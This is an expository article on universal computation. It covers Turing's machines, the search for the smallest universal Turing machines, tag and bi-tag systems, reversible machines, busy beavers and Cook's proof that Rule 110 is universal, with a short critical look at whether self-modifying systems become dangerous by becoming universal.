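# Turing Completeness and Self-Modifying Systems: How Little Machinery Universal Computation Needs

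## What universal computation is, and what the claim about self-modifying systems says

A universal computer can carry out any computation that any other computer can, given a suitable program and enough memory. Laptops and telephones are universal in this sense, and so are some imaginary devices whose complete rules fit on an index card. The idea comes from mathematical logic. In *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, the British mathematician Turing (1936) wanted to show that no mechanical procedure can decide which formulas of a certain formal logic are provable. He needed an exact definition of a mechanical procedure, so he described an imaginary machine that could carry one out. He then showed that one such machine could simulate any of the others.

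Later work found that universal machines can be very simple. This raises the worry that systems that change their own rules might become universal by accident, and gain some kind of general power along with universality. How justified this worry is depends a good deal on what its terms mean.

### Turing machines

A Turing machine has an endless tape divided into squares, each blank or holding one symbol from a finite list. A head reads and writes one square at a time, and the machine is always in one of finitely many states. At each step, a table of rules uses only the current state and the symbol under the head to determine which symbol to write, whether the head moves one square left or right or stays put, and which state the machine enters next.

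Turing's first example has four rules. It starts in state 1 on a blank tape and prints 0 and 1 alternately for ever.

| State | Reads | Action | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | blank | write 0, move right | 2 |
| 2 | blank | move right | 3 |
| 3 | blank | write 1, move right | 4 |
| 4 | blank | move right | 1 |

In its first step the machine finds a blank, writes 0, moves right and enters state 2. It then passes over a square and enters state 3, where it writes 1, moves right and enters state 4. After passing over one more square it is back in state 1, on the fifth square, with "0, blank, 1, blank" behind it. The next four steps do the same. Turing kept every other square free for rough notes that a machine could later erase.

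This machine never reads what it has written, so it uses the tape only for output. Turing's second example also uses the tape as memory. It prints 0 0 1 0 1 1 0 1 1 1 and so on, with each run of 1s one longer than the last. No fixed number of states could hold a count that grows without limit, so the machine keeps the count on the tape, which lets a finite table deal with numbers of any size. The machine puts an x beside every 1 in the latest run, goes to the end of the sequence and prints a 1. It then goes back to the x's, erasing them one at a time and printing another 1 at the end for each.

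The number of rules depends on the format used to write them. If a single rule may contain several moves, Turing's first machine needs only one state and three rules: on a blank, write 0; on a 0, go two squares right and write 1; on a 1, go two squares right and write 0. Anyone who calls a machine "small" therefore needs to specify the format.

### The universal machine

A rule table is finite text, so it can be written on a tape. Turing wrote state number *i* as D followed by *i* A's, and symbol number *j* as D followed by *j* C's, with D alone for the blank. He used L, R and N for the moves and semicolons to separate the rules. In the first rule in the table above, the machine in state 1 reads a blank, writes 0, moves right and enters state 2. This rule becomes DADDCRDAA. Replacing each letter and semicolon with a digit turns the whole four-rule machine into a single 47-digit number.

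The universal machine is a Turing machine that starts with such a description on its tape and then imitates the machine described. On the tape after the description, it writes successive records of the other machine's tape contents, head position and state, using the same letters. To imitate one step, it finds the current state and scanned symbol in the latest record and compares them, letter by letter, with the start of each rule until it finds a match. If that rule prints a 0 or a 1, the universal machine prints it too. Then it writes a new record with the change the rule prescribes, erases its working marks and begins again.

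The imitation is slow, because each step requires a search through the rules and a new copy of the record. But the universal machine's own table stays the same whichever machine it imitates. Turing reached the universal machine through an intermediate design, a machine with another machine's rules built in, which it consults at each step. The main remaining step is to treat those rules as replaceable.

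### Universal and Turing-complete

"Universal" describes a single machine that accepts descriptions of other machines. "Turing-complete" is a wider term for any rule system that can simulate every Turing machine. Such a system could be a programming language, a game, or a cellular automaton, which is a grid of cells that all update at once, each by the same rule applied to its neighbourhood. The system may have no tape and no obvious place to put a program, so someone has to supply a way to read off the result and an encoding, which is a computable translation of the program and its input into a starting configuration.

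The wider term has never been as exact as the narrower one. Turing built a universal machine without formally specifying Turing completeness, as *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) points out. The forum essay *Turing-Complete vs Turing-Universal* puts the difference in the translation: a universal machine takes in bits and imitates its target exactly, while a Turing-complete system need only do so after translation. (Its author concedes that this usage is not standard, and many writers use the two words interchangeably.)

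The difficulty is deciding how much the translation may compute. If it may perform any computation, even the digits of a fixed number might count as Turing-complete, because the translation could compute the answer itself and then search the digits for a match. One reply to the essay suggests that the translation should not itself be Turing-complete. That seems a sensible rule of thumb, and it matters most for very small machines, where an elaborate starting configuration can do computation we would expect the rules to do.

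### What Turing machines can and cannot compute

Strictly, calling a machine universal means only that it can imitate every Turing machine. The Church-Turing thesis, named after Turing and the American logician Alonzo Church, extends this to computation in general. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) gives the common wording that a Turing machine can carry out every effective computation, where an effective method is, roughly, one that consists of a finite number of exact instructions. Turing argued for the thesis by considering a person who calculates on squared paper. Such a person can take in only so many symbols at a glance, has a limited number of distinguishable states of mind, and changes the page a little at a time, and a machine can reproduce each of these small operations. He also pointed out that his definition agreed with Church's very different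 one, and that his machines could compute large classes of numbers. He admitted that all such arguments are "fundamentally, appeals to intuition", and nobody can prove the thesis outright, because "effective computation" is an informal notion. The thesis concerns what step-by-step methods can achieve, not how fast they achieve it, and it does not imply that a mind or a physical process must work by such a method.

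Some well-defined questions have no mechanical answer. The best known is the halting problem, which asks whether a given machine will ever stop on a given input. Turing treated a closely related problem, because he wanted his machines to run for ever. He asked whether a machine could decide, from another machine's description, if that machine will go on printing digits without end. Suppose that a machine D could decide this. We could then combine D with the universal machine to make a new machine, H. H goes through the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, and uses D to pick out those that describe endlessly printing machines. It prints the first digit of the first such machine's output, the second digit of the second machine's output, and so on. H never runs out of such machines, so it prints for ever too. But eventually H reaches its own number. D must classify H as endlessly printing, and H must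 then work out a digit of its own output, which it can obtain only by already having it. H gets stuck there and prints nothing more, so D was wrong, and no such D can exist. This result rules out a single method that works for every machine, but particular cases can still be settled. For example, the four-rule machine above plainly never stops.

### Finite memory

Strictly speaking, no physical computer is universal, because none has an endless tape. A machine with a fixed amount of memory has only finitely many overall states, so if it runs long enough without stopping, it must return to an earlier state and repeat itself from then on. The formal notion applies to a computer "if equipped with a memory of infinite size", as Haigh, Priestley and Rope put it in *Reconsidering the Stored-Program Concept*. In practice, calling a computer universal means that it can run any program whose demands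 on memory and time it can meet, without anyone having to rebuild the processor for a new task.

Even in the idealised case, a processor can reach only a fixed amount of memory, however much is attached, if its instructions have a fixed length and contain absolute memory addresses. Rojas works through this problem in *Conditional Branching is not Necessary for Universal Computation in von Neumann Computers*. His remedy is to count addresses from the current instruction and let the program copy itself along the memory, so that it is always close to the data it is working on.

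### Self-modifying systems

A program that copies itself around in this way is a self-modifying system, meaning a system whose operation can change the rules, code or parameters that govern its later operation. The definition is broad and includes simple cases. Under the MS-DOS operating system, for example, a script could start a menu program, and before closing, the menu program could add a line to the script that called whatever the user had chosen. Because MS-DOS read the script from disk one command at a time, it would then execute a line that had not existed when the script began.

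The other standard example is the stored-program computer, which keeps its instructions in the same memory as its data and so can overwrite them. In the simple computer that Rojas describes, a LOAD instruction has its address written into it. To load from whatever address is stored in cell A instead, the program adds the number in A to the code for LOAD and writes the sum into a later cell that held a zero as a placeholder. When the processor reaches that cell, it executes the instruction the program has just made. Rojas shows that with such methods, and given enough memory, four instructions are enough for universal computation: load, store, add one, and jump unconditionally.

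Early designers relied on self-modification for ordinary purposes. The 1945 design for the EDVAC, an American computer that strongly influenced later ones, had no conditional branch instruction. As Haigh and colleagues explain, a program could end a loop, choose between two courses or step through a table only by altering its own instructions. One bit in each word of memory marked the word as code or data, and writing to a code word changed only the address in it, never the operation. Later designs dropped that restriction, but they also added branch instructions and better ways of addressing memory, so programs had much less need to alter themselves. For decades, programmers have considered self-modification bad practice outside systems software such as loaders.

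Whether a system counts as self-modifying depends on which parts of it are treated as rules and which as data. A program on the tape of a universal machine can rewrite itself completely while the machine's rule table stays unchanged. Similarly, a program on an ordinary computer can rewrite itself without changing the processor's circuits.

### The claim in three parts

The argument that self-modification creates risk has three steps, none of which guarantees the next. The first is that universal computation needs little machinery. The second is that a system that keeps changing will therefore acquire that machinery easily. The third is that a system that has acquired it has a general power that matters for risk.

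How small a universal machine can be is a mathematical question. Wolfram Science's *Universality in Turing Machines and Other Systems* discusses how complicated the rules have to be. A universal machine constructed in 1962 has seven states and four symbols, which shows that at most 28 rules are enough. Esolang's *Turing tarpit*, a wiki page, reproduces Allen Brady's recollection of a conversation around 1964 with John McCarthy, the inventor of the programming language Lisp. McCarthy said that he and others had expected to learn a great deal about computability from the smallest universal machine, but that "of course that wouldn't be so".

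A small universal machine can still be hard to find. Each of those 28 rules has 56 possible forms (four symbols to write, two directions, seven next states), which makes about 10^49 possible tables, not counting those with halting rules. We can infer almost nothing from the existence of one universal table about how common the others are, or whether a given process of change tends towards any of them. Some processes can never reach one. For example, a thermostat that adjusts its own target temperature is self-modifying by the definition above, but those adjustments cannot make it programmable.

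A universal machine with a blank tape has no useful abilities. Universality means that it can run a program for any task that has one, once someone or something has found the program and supplied enough time and memory. A laptop is just as universal before its owner installs a chess program, but it cannot yet play chess. A universal system may not even be able to reproduce itself, although it can run programs that print their own description. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* argues that this ability depends on details of how a physical system carries out its computation.

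Self-modifying systems could still be dangerous if this last step failed. A program too limited to simulate a Turing machine can do harm if it controls a power station, and it may do so because it has changed its own settings. What the program controls and how it changed would then explain the harm without any appeal to universality.

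## The smallest known universal Turing machines

The evidence that universal computation needs little machinery comes largely from a search that Claude Shannon began in 1956. He proved that a universal Turing machine needs only two states if it has enough symbols, and only two symbols if it has enough states. He then asked how small the product of the number of states and the number of symbols could be. A machine with m states and n symbols, called an (m,n) machine, has at most one rule for each combination of state and scanned symbol, so it has at most m × n rules.

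*Small universal Turing machines* (Neary, 2008) lists the early attempts. In 1958 Ikeno had a (10,6) machine, with a state-symbol product of 60. Over the next few years Shigeru Watanabe and Marvin Minsky took turns lowering the record to 48, then 42, then 40. In 1962 Minsky reached 28 with a (7,4) machine that has 27 rules. The smallest universal machines since then have all used some version of his method.

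### Tag systems

Minsky's machine simulates a tag system, a simpler kind of device, which in turn simulates another Turing machine. A tag system has a string of symbols and a list that gives a word for each symbol. At each step it reads the first symbol of the string, appends that symbol's word to the end, and deletes a fixed number of symbols from the front (two in a 2-tag system). It halts when the string is too short for the next deletion.

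The logician Emil Post invented tag systems in the 1920s. He hoped to prove that their behaviour was predictable, but he could not do so even for some very simple ones. One of his examples deletes three symbols at a time and appends 00 after reading a 0 and 1101 after reading a 1. Its halting problem was still open when Neary and Woods surveyed the subject in *Tag Systems and the Complexity of Simple Programs* (2015).

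The same survey mentions a 2-tag system with only three rules, which Liesbeth De Mol found. After reading an a, it appends bc; after a b, it appends a; and after a c, it appends aaa. Starting from three a's, it runs like this:

| String | Symbol read | Word appended | Symbols deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| aaa | a | bc | aa |
| abc | a | bc | ab |
| cbc | c | aaa | cb |
| caaa | c | aaa | ca |
| aaaaa | | | |

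Three a's have become five. Five then become eight, eight become four, four become two, and two become one, and then the system halts because the string is too short. In general, an even number n of a's becomes n/2, and an odd number n greater than one becomes (3n + 1)/2.

The system can treat odd and even numbers differently because it reads only every second symbol. If the number of a's is even, it replaces them all with copies of bc, then reads the b's and skips the c's. Each b produces one a, which halves the number. If the number is odd, one a is left over. The system deletes this a together with the b that follows it, so it then reads the c's and skips the b's, and each c produces three a's. These are the steps of the Collatz problem, which asks whether repeatedly halving even numbers, and tripling odd numbers and adding one, always leads to 1. The problem is unsolved, so nobody knows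 whether this three-rule system halts from every string of a's.

Minsky proved in 1961 that some tag systems are universal, and he and John Cocke soon showed that deleting two symbols at a time is enough. Their proof uses little more than the halving and the test for oddness in the example. If a Turing machine's only symbols are 0 and 1, we can treat the tape on each side of its head as a binary number, with the least significant digit nearest the head. When the head moves one square, one number doubles, sometimes with 1 added, and the other halves. The remainder from the halving is the symbol in the head's new square. The 2-tag system stores both numbers as runs of repeated symbols and does this arithmetic on them.

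Two symbols are also enough for a universal tag system, as Neary showed in 2015, but the system must delete more than two symbols at each step. De Mol had already proved that the halting problem is decidable for 2-tag systems with two symbols.

### Bi-tag systems

Neary and Woods (2009), in *Four Small Universal Turing Machines*, made their machines smaller still by having them imitate a variant of the tag system they call a bi-tag system. Its string holds the symbols of a Turing machine's tape without turning them into numbers, along with one special symbol that marks the head's position and records the current state. When an ordinary symbol is at the front of the string, the system moves it to the back. When the special symbol is at the front, the system deletes it and the next symbol, then appends one or two ordinary symbols and a new special symbol.

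Suppose the string is e₂0001, and the rule for e₂ followed by 0 is to append 1e₃. This corresponds to a Turing machine in state 2 that reads a 0, writes a 1 and enters state 3. The string becomes 0011e₃. The system then moves the four ordinary symbols to the back one at a time, which gives e₃0011. The special symbol is at the front again, so the next rule can apply.

The string therefore works like a circular tape with a head that only moves clockwise. A Turing machine's head must also move left, which Neary and Woods simulate by shifting the tape. The head marks its position and goes once round the circle, moving each symbol one place clockwise. When it returns to the mark, it is one place further back relative to the symbols. The tape can grow because a rule may append two ordinary symbols in exchange for one.

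### How a small machine finds and copies a rule

The (9,3) machine of Neary and Woods has three symbols: the blank c, a counting symbol b and a marker δ. The left part of its tape holds the rules of the bi-tag system, and the right part holds the system's current string. Each symbol in the string is a run of b's whose length serves as the address of a rule.

If the bi-tag system has q ordinary symbols, the i-th is a run of 4i − 1 b's, and the j-th special symbol is a run of 4jq b's. A marker follows each ordinary symbol, but none separates a special symbol from the ordinary symbol after it, so the machine reads the two as a single run of 4jq + 4i − 1 b's. With two ordinary and two special symbols, for example, the ordinary symbols have lengths 3 and 7, and the four possible pairs have lengths 11, 15, 19 and 23. No two lengths are the same, so each identifies one rule, and the machine needs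 no extra states to handle the rules for pairs.

To find a rule, the head starts at the first uncounted b, moves left to the first section of the rule list not yet crossed off, and crosses it off by changing its c's to b's. It then returns for the next b. When the run of b's ends, the machine has crossed off one section for each b in the run. The encoding spaces the rules so that the right one comes next.

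The machine then copies out that rule's word, which consists of pairs of c's with markers among them. The head reads the word from right to left. For each pair, it goes to the far end of the string and prints a δ if a marker is just to the left of the pair, or a b otherwise. It changes each pair to b's as it goes, to keep its place. The word for the first ordinary symbol, which the system only has to move to the back, ends in a marker followed by eight c's. The first three pairs the head reads produce bbb and the last produces δ, which together are the code for the symbol itself. Two markers in a row signal the end of the word.

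Finally, the head moves right and changes the b's in the rule list back to c's. The string is also made of b's, so the machine finds where to stop by switching between two states at every b. Every section of the rule list has an even number of b's, so the machine reaches each marker there in the first state. The run the machine has just used has an odd number, so it reaches the marker after that run in the second state, deletes the marker and starts on the next symbol.

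The run for the halting symbol is so long that the head moves past all the rules on the tape to a block at the far left, where the machine has no instruction for its current state and the symbol it reads, and so it halts.

The simulation relies heavily on the encoding, which involves translating the Turing machine into a bi-tag system, numbering the symbols, and choosing run lengths that make the counts correct. But this translation follows fixed steps and never runs the program, so the universal machine still does the computing.

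### The record holders

Yurii Rogozhin took up Minsky's method in the Soviet Union in the 1970s, and looked for machines with few states as well as machines with few symbols. Woods and Neary (2015), in *Yurii Rogozhin's Contributions to the Field of Small Universal Turing Machines*, credit him with reducing the open cases to a finite number. If some (m,n) machine is universal, then so is some machine of every larger size, because we can always add states and symbols that it never uses. Rogozhin found universal machines at enough sizes, from two states up to two symbols, to leave only a finite corner undecided. (He told Woods and Neary that this had been good practice for the concise programs he later wrote, and proved correct, for the Soviet space programme.)

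Improvements after that were small. The (7,4) machine went from Minsky's 27 rules to 26 and then to 25, but for decades nobody found a universal machine with four symbols and fewer than seven states, until Neary and Woods found their (6,4) machine. The table below lists the universal machines that no other known one beats or equals in both states and symbols.

| States | Symbols | Product | Rules | Found by | Imitates |
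|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18 | 36 | at most 35 | Rogozhin | 2-tag systems |
| 3 | 9 | 27 | at most 26 | Kudlek and Rogozhin | 2-tag systems |
| 4 | 6 | 24 | 22 | Rogozhin | 2-tag systems |
| 5 | 5 | 25 | 22 | Neary and Woods | bi-tag systems |
| 6 | 4 | 24 | 23 | Neary and Woods | bi-tag systems |
| 9 | 3 | 27 | 26 | Neary and Woods | bi-tag systems |
| 15 | 2 | 30 | 29 | Neary and Woods | bi-tag systems |

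A machine of this kind halts by reaching an empty table entry, so it must have at least one, and the two upper limits allow for this. The best answer to Shannon's question so far is 24, which two machines reach. The fewest rules is 22, which both the (4,6) and (5,5) machines have. Rogozhin presented his (4,6) machine in 1979. *On Small Universal Reversible Turing Machines* (Yokoyama, October 2026) still cited the same seven sizes.

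The (15,2) machine has the fewest states of any known universal machine with two symbols. This is its complete rule table. Each entry gives the symbol to write, the direction to move (L or R) and the next state. The blank symbol is again c.

| State | Reads c | Reads b |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | c R 2 | b R 1 |
| 2 | b R 3 | b R 1 |
| 3 | c L 7 | c L 5 |
| 4 | c L 6 | b L 5 |
| 5 | b R 1 | b L 4 |
| 6 | b L 4 | b L 4 |
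| 7 | c L 8 | b L 7 |
| 8 | b L 9 | b L 7 |
| 9 | c R 1 | b L 10 |
| 10 | b L 11 | halt |
| 11 | c R 12 | b R 14 |
| 12 | c R 13 | b R 12 |
| 13 | c L 2 | b R 12 |
| 14 | c L 3 | c R 15 |
| 15 | c R 14 | b R 14 |

(The article's text has the machine halting when it reads c in state 10. This seems to be a misprint, since the table has a rule for that case and the authors' own example of halting ends on a b.)

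The machine goes through the same three stages as the (9,3) machine: finding, copying and restoring. It has only two symbols, too few to reserve any as markers, so it treats the squares in pairs and uses cc, cb, bc and bb as four letters. In the rule list, cc and cb are ordinary letters, and bc and bb are their crossed-off versions. States 1 to 6 find the rule, states 7 to 13 copy it together with states 1 to 3, and states 14 and 15 restore the list by writing a c in the first square of each pair. Much of the saving comes from using the same states for more than one job, as with states 1 to 3.

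Machines this small help prove that no algorithm can solve certain other problems. In *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is Undecidable*, Rote (2024) studied devices with a finite memory that read a word and flip coins as they go. He proved that no algorithm can always tell whether such a device accepts some word with more than a given probability, even if everything about the device except its starting distribution is fixed. His proof turns the rules of a universal machine into matrices, so fewer rules mean fewer matrices. Of the machines he compared, the (15,2) machine gave the fewest, 53.

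### Sizes that are too small

To show that a size is too small, someone has to prove that no machine of that size is universal, and for this the definition has to be exact. In Neary's version, a machine U is universal if there are computable functions f and h such that

M(c) = h(U(f(M, c)))

for every Turing machine M and every starting configuration c. The function f encodes M and c on U's tape, U runs until it halts, and h decodes the result. It follows that U halts exactly when M does. A method for deciding whether U halts from any given tape would therefore also decide whether any Turing machine halts, and no such method exists. So if the halting problem is decidable for all machines of a certain size, none of them can be universal in this sense.

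Machines with one symbol are easy to rule out as universal, because they cannot record anything on the tape. Shannon's proof for machines with one state defined universality too narrowly, and Gabor Herman gave a general proof in 1968. Minsky reported that he and Daniel Bobrow had ruled out (2,2) machines "by a tedious reduction to thirty-odd cases (unpublishable)". Liudmila Pavlotskaya published a proof for that size in 1973 and one for (3,2) machines in 1978. She also claimed the result for (2,3) machines but never published a proof, so we should probably treat it as less certain than the others. Yokoyama omits (2,3) from his list of excluded sizes.

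*The complexity of small universal Turing machines* (Neary and Woods, 2011) explains that these results depend on two conventions. The tape must be blank apart from a finite input, and one entry in the rule table must be reserved for halting. A machine could instead signal that it has finished by, for instance, repeating a configuration or passing through a particular sequence of states. A machine with a rule for every entry never halts, so its halting problem is trivially decidable, but we cannot infer from this what else it can compute. This is why Wolfram's (2,3) machine, which never halts and needs a specially prepared tape, does not contradict Pavlotskaya's claim.

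If we accept that claim, 39 sizes remain undecided:

| States | Undecided numbers of symbols |
|---|---|
| 2 | 4 to 17 |
| 3 | 3 to 8 |
| 4 | 2 to 5 |
| 5 | 2 to 4 |
| 6 to 8 | 2 and 3 |
| 9 to 14 | 2 |

Some of these sizes will be very hard to exclude. Maurice Margenstern, Claudio Baiocchi and Pascal Michel have built machines that carry out the steps of the Collatz problem at several of them, including (10,2), (5,3), (4,4), (3,4) and (2,8). Woods and Neary point out that a method that could always tell whether a machine of one of these sizes ever gets from one given configuration to another would also settle the Collatz problem. Michel has found machines that carry out similar calculations at (5,2), (3,3) and (2,4). These results help to explain why the lower bounds for ordinary machines have not moved since 1978. They are not evidence that universal machines of these sizes exist, since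 a process can be hard to predict without being programmable.

### Busy beavers

The related busy beaver problem has seen more recent progress. Tibor Rado posed it in 1962. Among two-symbol machines with a given number of states that halt when started on a blank tape, he asked how many 1s a machine can leave on the tape and how many steps it can take. For one, two, three and four states, the largest numbers of 1s are 1, 4, 6 and 13. For five states, Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock published a machine in 1990 that halts after 47,176,870 steps, but they could not prove that this was the maximum.

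In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge proved that no (5,2) machine started on a blank tape halts after more than 47,176,870 steps, and checked the proof with the proof assistant Coq. This solves the halting problem for (5,2) machines on blank tapes, because any machine still running after that many steps will run forever.

That doesn't rule out a universal (5,2) machine, because a universal machine gets its program from the tape, and the proof covers only blank tapes. The (15,2) machine, for example, can run any program given the right input, but its behaviour on a blank tape is completely predictable. Starting in state 1, it writes a b to the right of its starting square and another to the left, then sweeps back and forth forever, adding one more b at each end on every sweep and leaving a blank between neighbouring b's. A five-state machine could in principle be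 just as predictable on a blank tape and still be universal. To exclude this, someone would have to decide halting for every finite input, which is a much larger task.

### Reversible machines

A Turing machine is reversible if each of its configurations has at most one predecessor, so that it never loses information and we can always run it backwards. This restricts the rule table strongly, because any two rules that lead to the same state must move the head in the same direction and write different symbols. Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that reversible machines can do everything that ordinary ones can, but the known universal reversible machines are considerably larger than the smallest ordinary ones.

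Kenichi Morita's 2017 book lists nine universal reversible machines, ranging from (138,2) to (3,36654). Yokoyama's 2026 preprint adds nine more: (85,2), (10,7), (9,8), (8,21), (7,26), (6,28), (5,36), (4,38) and (3,600). Compared with any one machine on Morita's list, each new machine has fewer states or fewer symbols.

Most of the reduction in size comes from better ways of replacing states with extra symbols. Morita's method turns any reversible machine into one with four states. Four states are too few to record the original machine's state, so the new machine stores that state's number on the tape, as a counter attached to the symbol under the head. When the head moves to an adjacent square, the counter must move too. The machine goes back and forth between the two squares, subtracting one from the old counter and adding one to the new, until it has transferred the whole number.

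This takes many symbols because each original symbol needs a separate version for every value of the counter. Morita also doubled the number of versions by marking each counter "up" or "down", so that the machine could tell the old square from the new one. A (10,8) machine therefore becomes a four-state machine with (2 × 10 + 1) × 8 = 168 symbols. Yokoyama replaces the marks with two ranges of numbers, one for states entered by a right move and another for states entered by a left move, which cuts the total to (10 + 1) × 8 = 88. He then counts upwards in one direction and downwards in the other, so both can share the same five numbers and the machine needs only (5 + 1) × 8 = 48 symbols. He gets down to 38 by starting from his new (10,7) machine and using a computer search to merge symbols.

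Yokoyama also proves that no reversible machine with two states is universal, however many symbols it has. Morita had left this question open. The proof uses the fact that all the rules leading to a given state move the head in the same direction. In a two-state machine, the state therefore only records which way the head last moved. Whenever the head crosses a given point on the tape from left to right, it is in the same state, whatever has happened on the left. One side can therefore affect the other only through whether the head comes back, which makes halting decidable for every finite input. An ordinary two-state machine such as Rogozhin's (2,18) machine can be universal because its head can cross the point in either state, carrying one bit of information each time.

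A further proof shows that no reversible machine with three states and two symbols is universal, although it uses a stricter definition of universality than the two-state result does. Yokoyama formalised all these theorems in the proof assistant Lean 4. This makes a mistake in the reasoning very unlikely, but it cannot guarantee that the formal definitions capture what we mean by a universal machine. As a partial check, he ran Morita's nine machines in the formal model, and it reproduced all but one of the published step counts. He does not claim that any of his machines is the smallest possible. It is still unknown whether a reversible machine can be universal with three states and 3 to 599 symbols, or with two symbols and 4 to 84 states.

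## Rule 110 and machines that need a prepared background

The universal machines of Minsky, Rogozhin and their successors start on a tape that is blank except for a finite input. Universal machines can have much smaller rule tables if the tape instead starts with a fixed pattern repeating forever on each side of the input. Two such machines have only eight rules each, compared with 22 for the best blank-tape machines. Both eight-rule machines work by simulating Rule 110, a very simple cellular automaton.

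### The rule

Rule 110 acts on an endless row of cells, each holding 0 or 1. A cell's new value depends on its old value and on those of its left and right neighbours, which gives eight cases:

| Left, cell, right | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New value of cell | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The new values, read as a binary number, make 110, hence the name. Cook (2009), in *A Concrete View of Rule 110 Computation*, describes the same rule more briefly: a 0 becomes 1 if the cell to its right is 1, and a 1 becomes 0 if both of its neighbours are 1. All other cells stay as they are. Starting from a single 1 with 0s everywhere else, the first eight rows are:

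```
       1
      11
     111
    1101
   11111
  110001
 1110011
11010111
```

In the third row, for example, the middle 1 has a 1 on each side, so it becomes 0 in the fourth row. The pattern grows only to the left, because a 0 changes only if it has a 1 on its right.

Stephen Wolfram suspected in 1985 that Rule 110 was universal. According to MathWorld, his assistant Matthew Cook found the main elements of a proof in 1994 and published the proof in 2004. Wolfram Science's *Some Historical Notes* describe how, after a few months, Cook became increasingly convinced that nobody would ever prove the rule universal, but Wolfram insisted that he continue.

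### Gliders and collisions

Cook's proof uses a background that repeats the 14-cell block 00010011011111 along the row. Each step of the rule shifts this pattern four cells to the left. After seven steps it has moved 28 cells, or two blocks, so every cell has its original value again.

Small disturbances in the background can keep their shape and travel through it. Researchers call them gliders. The proof relies mainly on three:

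| Glider | Movement |
|---|---|
| A | two cells right every 3 steps |
| C₂ | none (its shape repeats every 7 steps) |
| Ē | eight cells left every 30 steps |

When two gliders meet, the outcome depends on their exact spacing. For an Ē and a C₂, it depends only on the remainder when we divide their distance, measured in units of the background pattern, by 4. With the right remainder, they pass through each other. For an Ē and a tight cluster of four A's, the outcome depends on the remainder after division by 6. One of the six remainders lets the Ē through. Three others turn it into a stationary C₂, but only one of those three suits the rest of Cook's construction.

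Gliders can therefore act as signals, and collisions as operations on them. Cook could set the gliders' spacing in advance to determine whether a moving glider would continue or stop and become part of a stored record. He still needed a kind of computation simple enough to build from these operations.

### Cyclic tag systems

Nobody knew how to build a Turing machine directly out of these gliders, and Richard (2008) noted in *Rule 110* that this was still true when he wrote his own version of the proof. Cook instead invented the cyclic tag system, a variant of Post's tag systems. It has a string of Ys and Ns and a list of words, which it cycles through in order. At each step it deletes the first symbol of the string and, if that symbol was a Y, appends the current word to the end. Either way, it then moves on to the next word. It halts when the string is empty.

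An ordinary tag system chooses its word by looking at which symbol it has read. A cyclic tag system has too few symbols for that, so it uses timing. For example, to convert De Mol's 2-tag system for the Collatz problem (a → bc, b → a, c → aaa), we write a as YNN, b as NYN and c as NNY. The list then has six words:

1. NYNNNY (the code for bc)
2. YNN (the code for a)
3. YNNYNNYNN (the code for aaa)
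4. three empty words, numbers 4 to 6

Starting from aaa, the cyclic system runs like this:

| String | Symbol read | Current word | Appended |
|---|---|---|---|
| YNNYNNYNN | Y | 1 | NYNNNY |
| NNYNNYNNNYNNNY | N | 2 | nothing |
| NYNNYNNNYNNNY | N | 3 | nothing |
| YNNYNNNYNNNY | Y | 4 | empty word |
| NNYNNNYNNNY | N | 5 | nothing |
| NYNNNYNNNY | N | 6 | nothing |
| YNNNYNNNY | | | |

The last string is the code for abc, which the 2-tag system produces from aaa in one step. The Y in each coded symbol reaches the front of the string just as the list reaches that symbol's word, so the system appends the right word without identifying the symbol. The three empty words let it delete the next symbol without appending anything. The same method converts any tag system into a cyclic tag system. Since some tag systems are universal, some cyclic tag systems are too.

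### How Rule 110 runs a cyclic tag system

In Cook's construction, the current string stays in place in the middle of the row. Each of its symbols consists of four C₂ gliders. As Wolfram Science's *The Rule 110 Cellular Automaton* explains, the two kinds of symbol differ only in the spacing between these gliders. The string is written in reverse, with its first symbol at the right-hand end.

The word list approaches from the right as a long series of gliders, with a cluster called a leader between each word and the next. A step of the cyclic tag system begins when a leader hits the first symbol of the string. The collision destroys the symbol and releases two waste gliders, which travel left and pass through everything they meet.

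If the symbol was an N, the collision also produces a "rejector", which deletes the gliders of the word coming in behind the leader. If the symbol was a Y, it produces an "acceptor", which turns those gliders into moving data. The next leader to arrive absorbs the rejector or acceptor, then hits the next symbol.

Moving data passes through the string without disturbing it and comes out on the left, at the back of the string. There it meets right-moving clusters of A gliders, which Cook calls ossifiers. Each ossifier turns one moving glider into a stationary C₂, so four ossifiers make one new symbol. The string has then lost a symbol from its front and gained a word at its back.

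Cellular automata do not halt, so Cook had to define a signal for the end of a computation. When the simulated Turing machine halts, the system stops appending words. The moving data runs out, and an ossifier eventually hits a stored symbol instead. This collision creates a kind of glider that appears at no other time, along with the sequence 01101001101000. The sequence appears if and only if the Turing machine halts, so an observer can watch for it.

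### What has to be on each side

The initial row has three parts. In the middle is the string. To its right is the word list, repeated forever. To its left are groups of four ossifiers, also repeated forever, with blocks of plain background between them. Inside a group, the gaps are 13, 11 and 12 blocks. The gap between groups has to be much longer, because an ossifier that arrives too early will hit the string. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* gives Cook's formula for the number of blocks:

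76 × (number of Y's in the list) + 80 × (number of N's) + 60 × (number of non-empty words) + 43 × (number of empty words)

Cook's construction also requires every non-empty word to have a length divisible by six. Otherwise, after a rejected word, the next leader would hit its symbol at the wrong spacing, or the waste gliders would collide with the ossifiers. The Collatz example meets this condition if we add three dummy symbols, so that each code has six letters. The list then contains 6 Y's, 30 N's, 3 non-empty words and 9 empty ones, which makes the gap 3,423 blocks.

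The formula works only if the system appends at least one non-empty word each time it goes through the list. Cook's translation from Turing machines guarantees this until the machine halts. For a system with no limit on how long it can go without appending a non-empty word, he suggests making each gap longer than the one before, but then the left side no longer repeats.

The construction needs endless patterns because it uses each ossifier and each copy of a word only once. Esolang's *Rule 110* adds that nobody knows whether Rule 110 is universal when it starts from a finite pattern. If the cyclic tag system is itself universal, its word list and the patterns on the two sides are the same for every program and input. Only the middle part differs, so the endless patterns don't contain the results of the computation. According to *Self-replication and Computational Universality*, the encoder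 that does the translation needs time proportional to the length of the string and a fixed amount of working memory, so it cannot be doing the computation itself.

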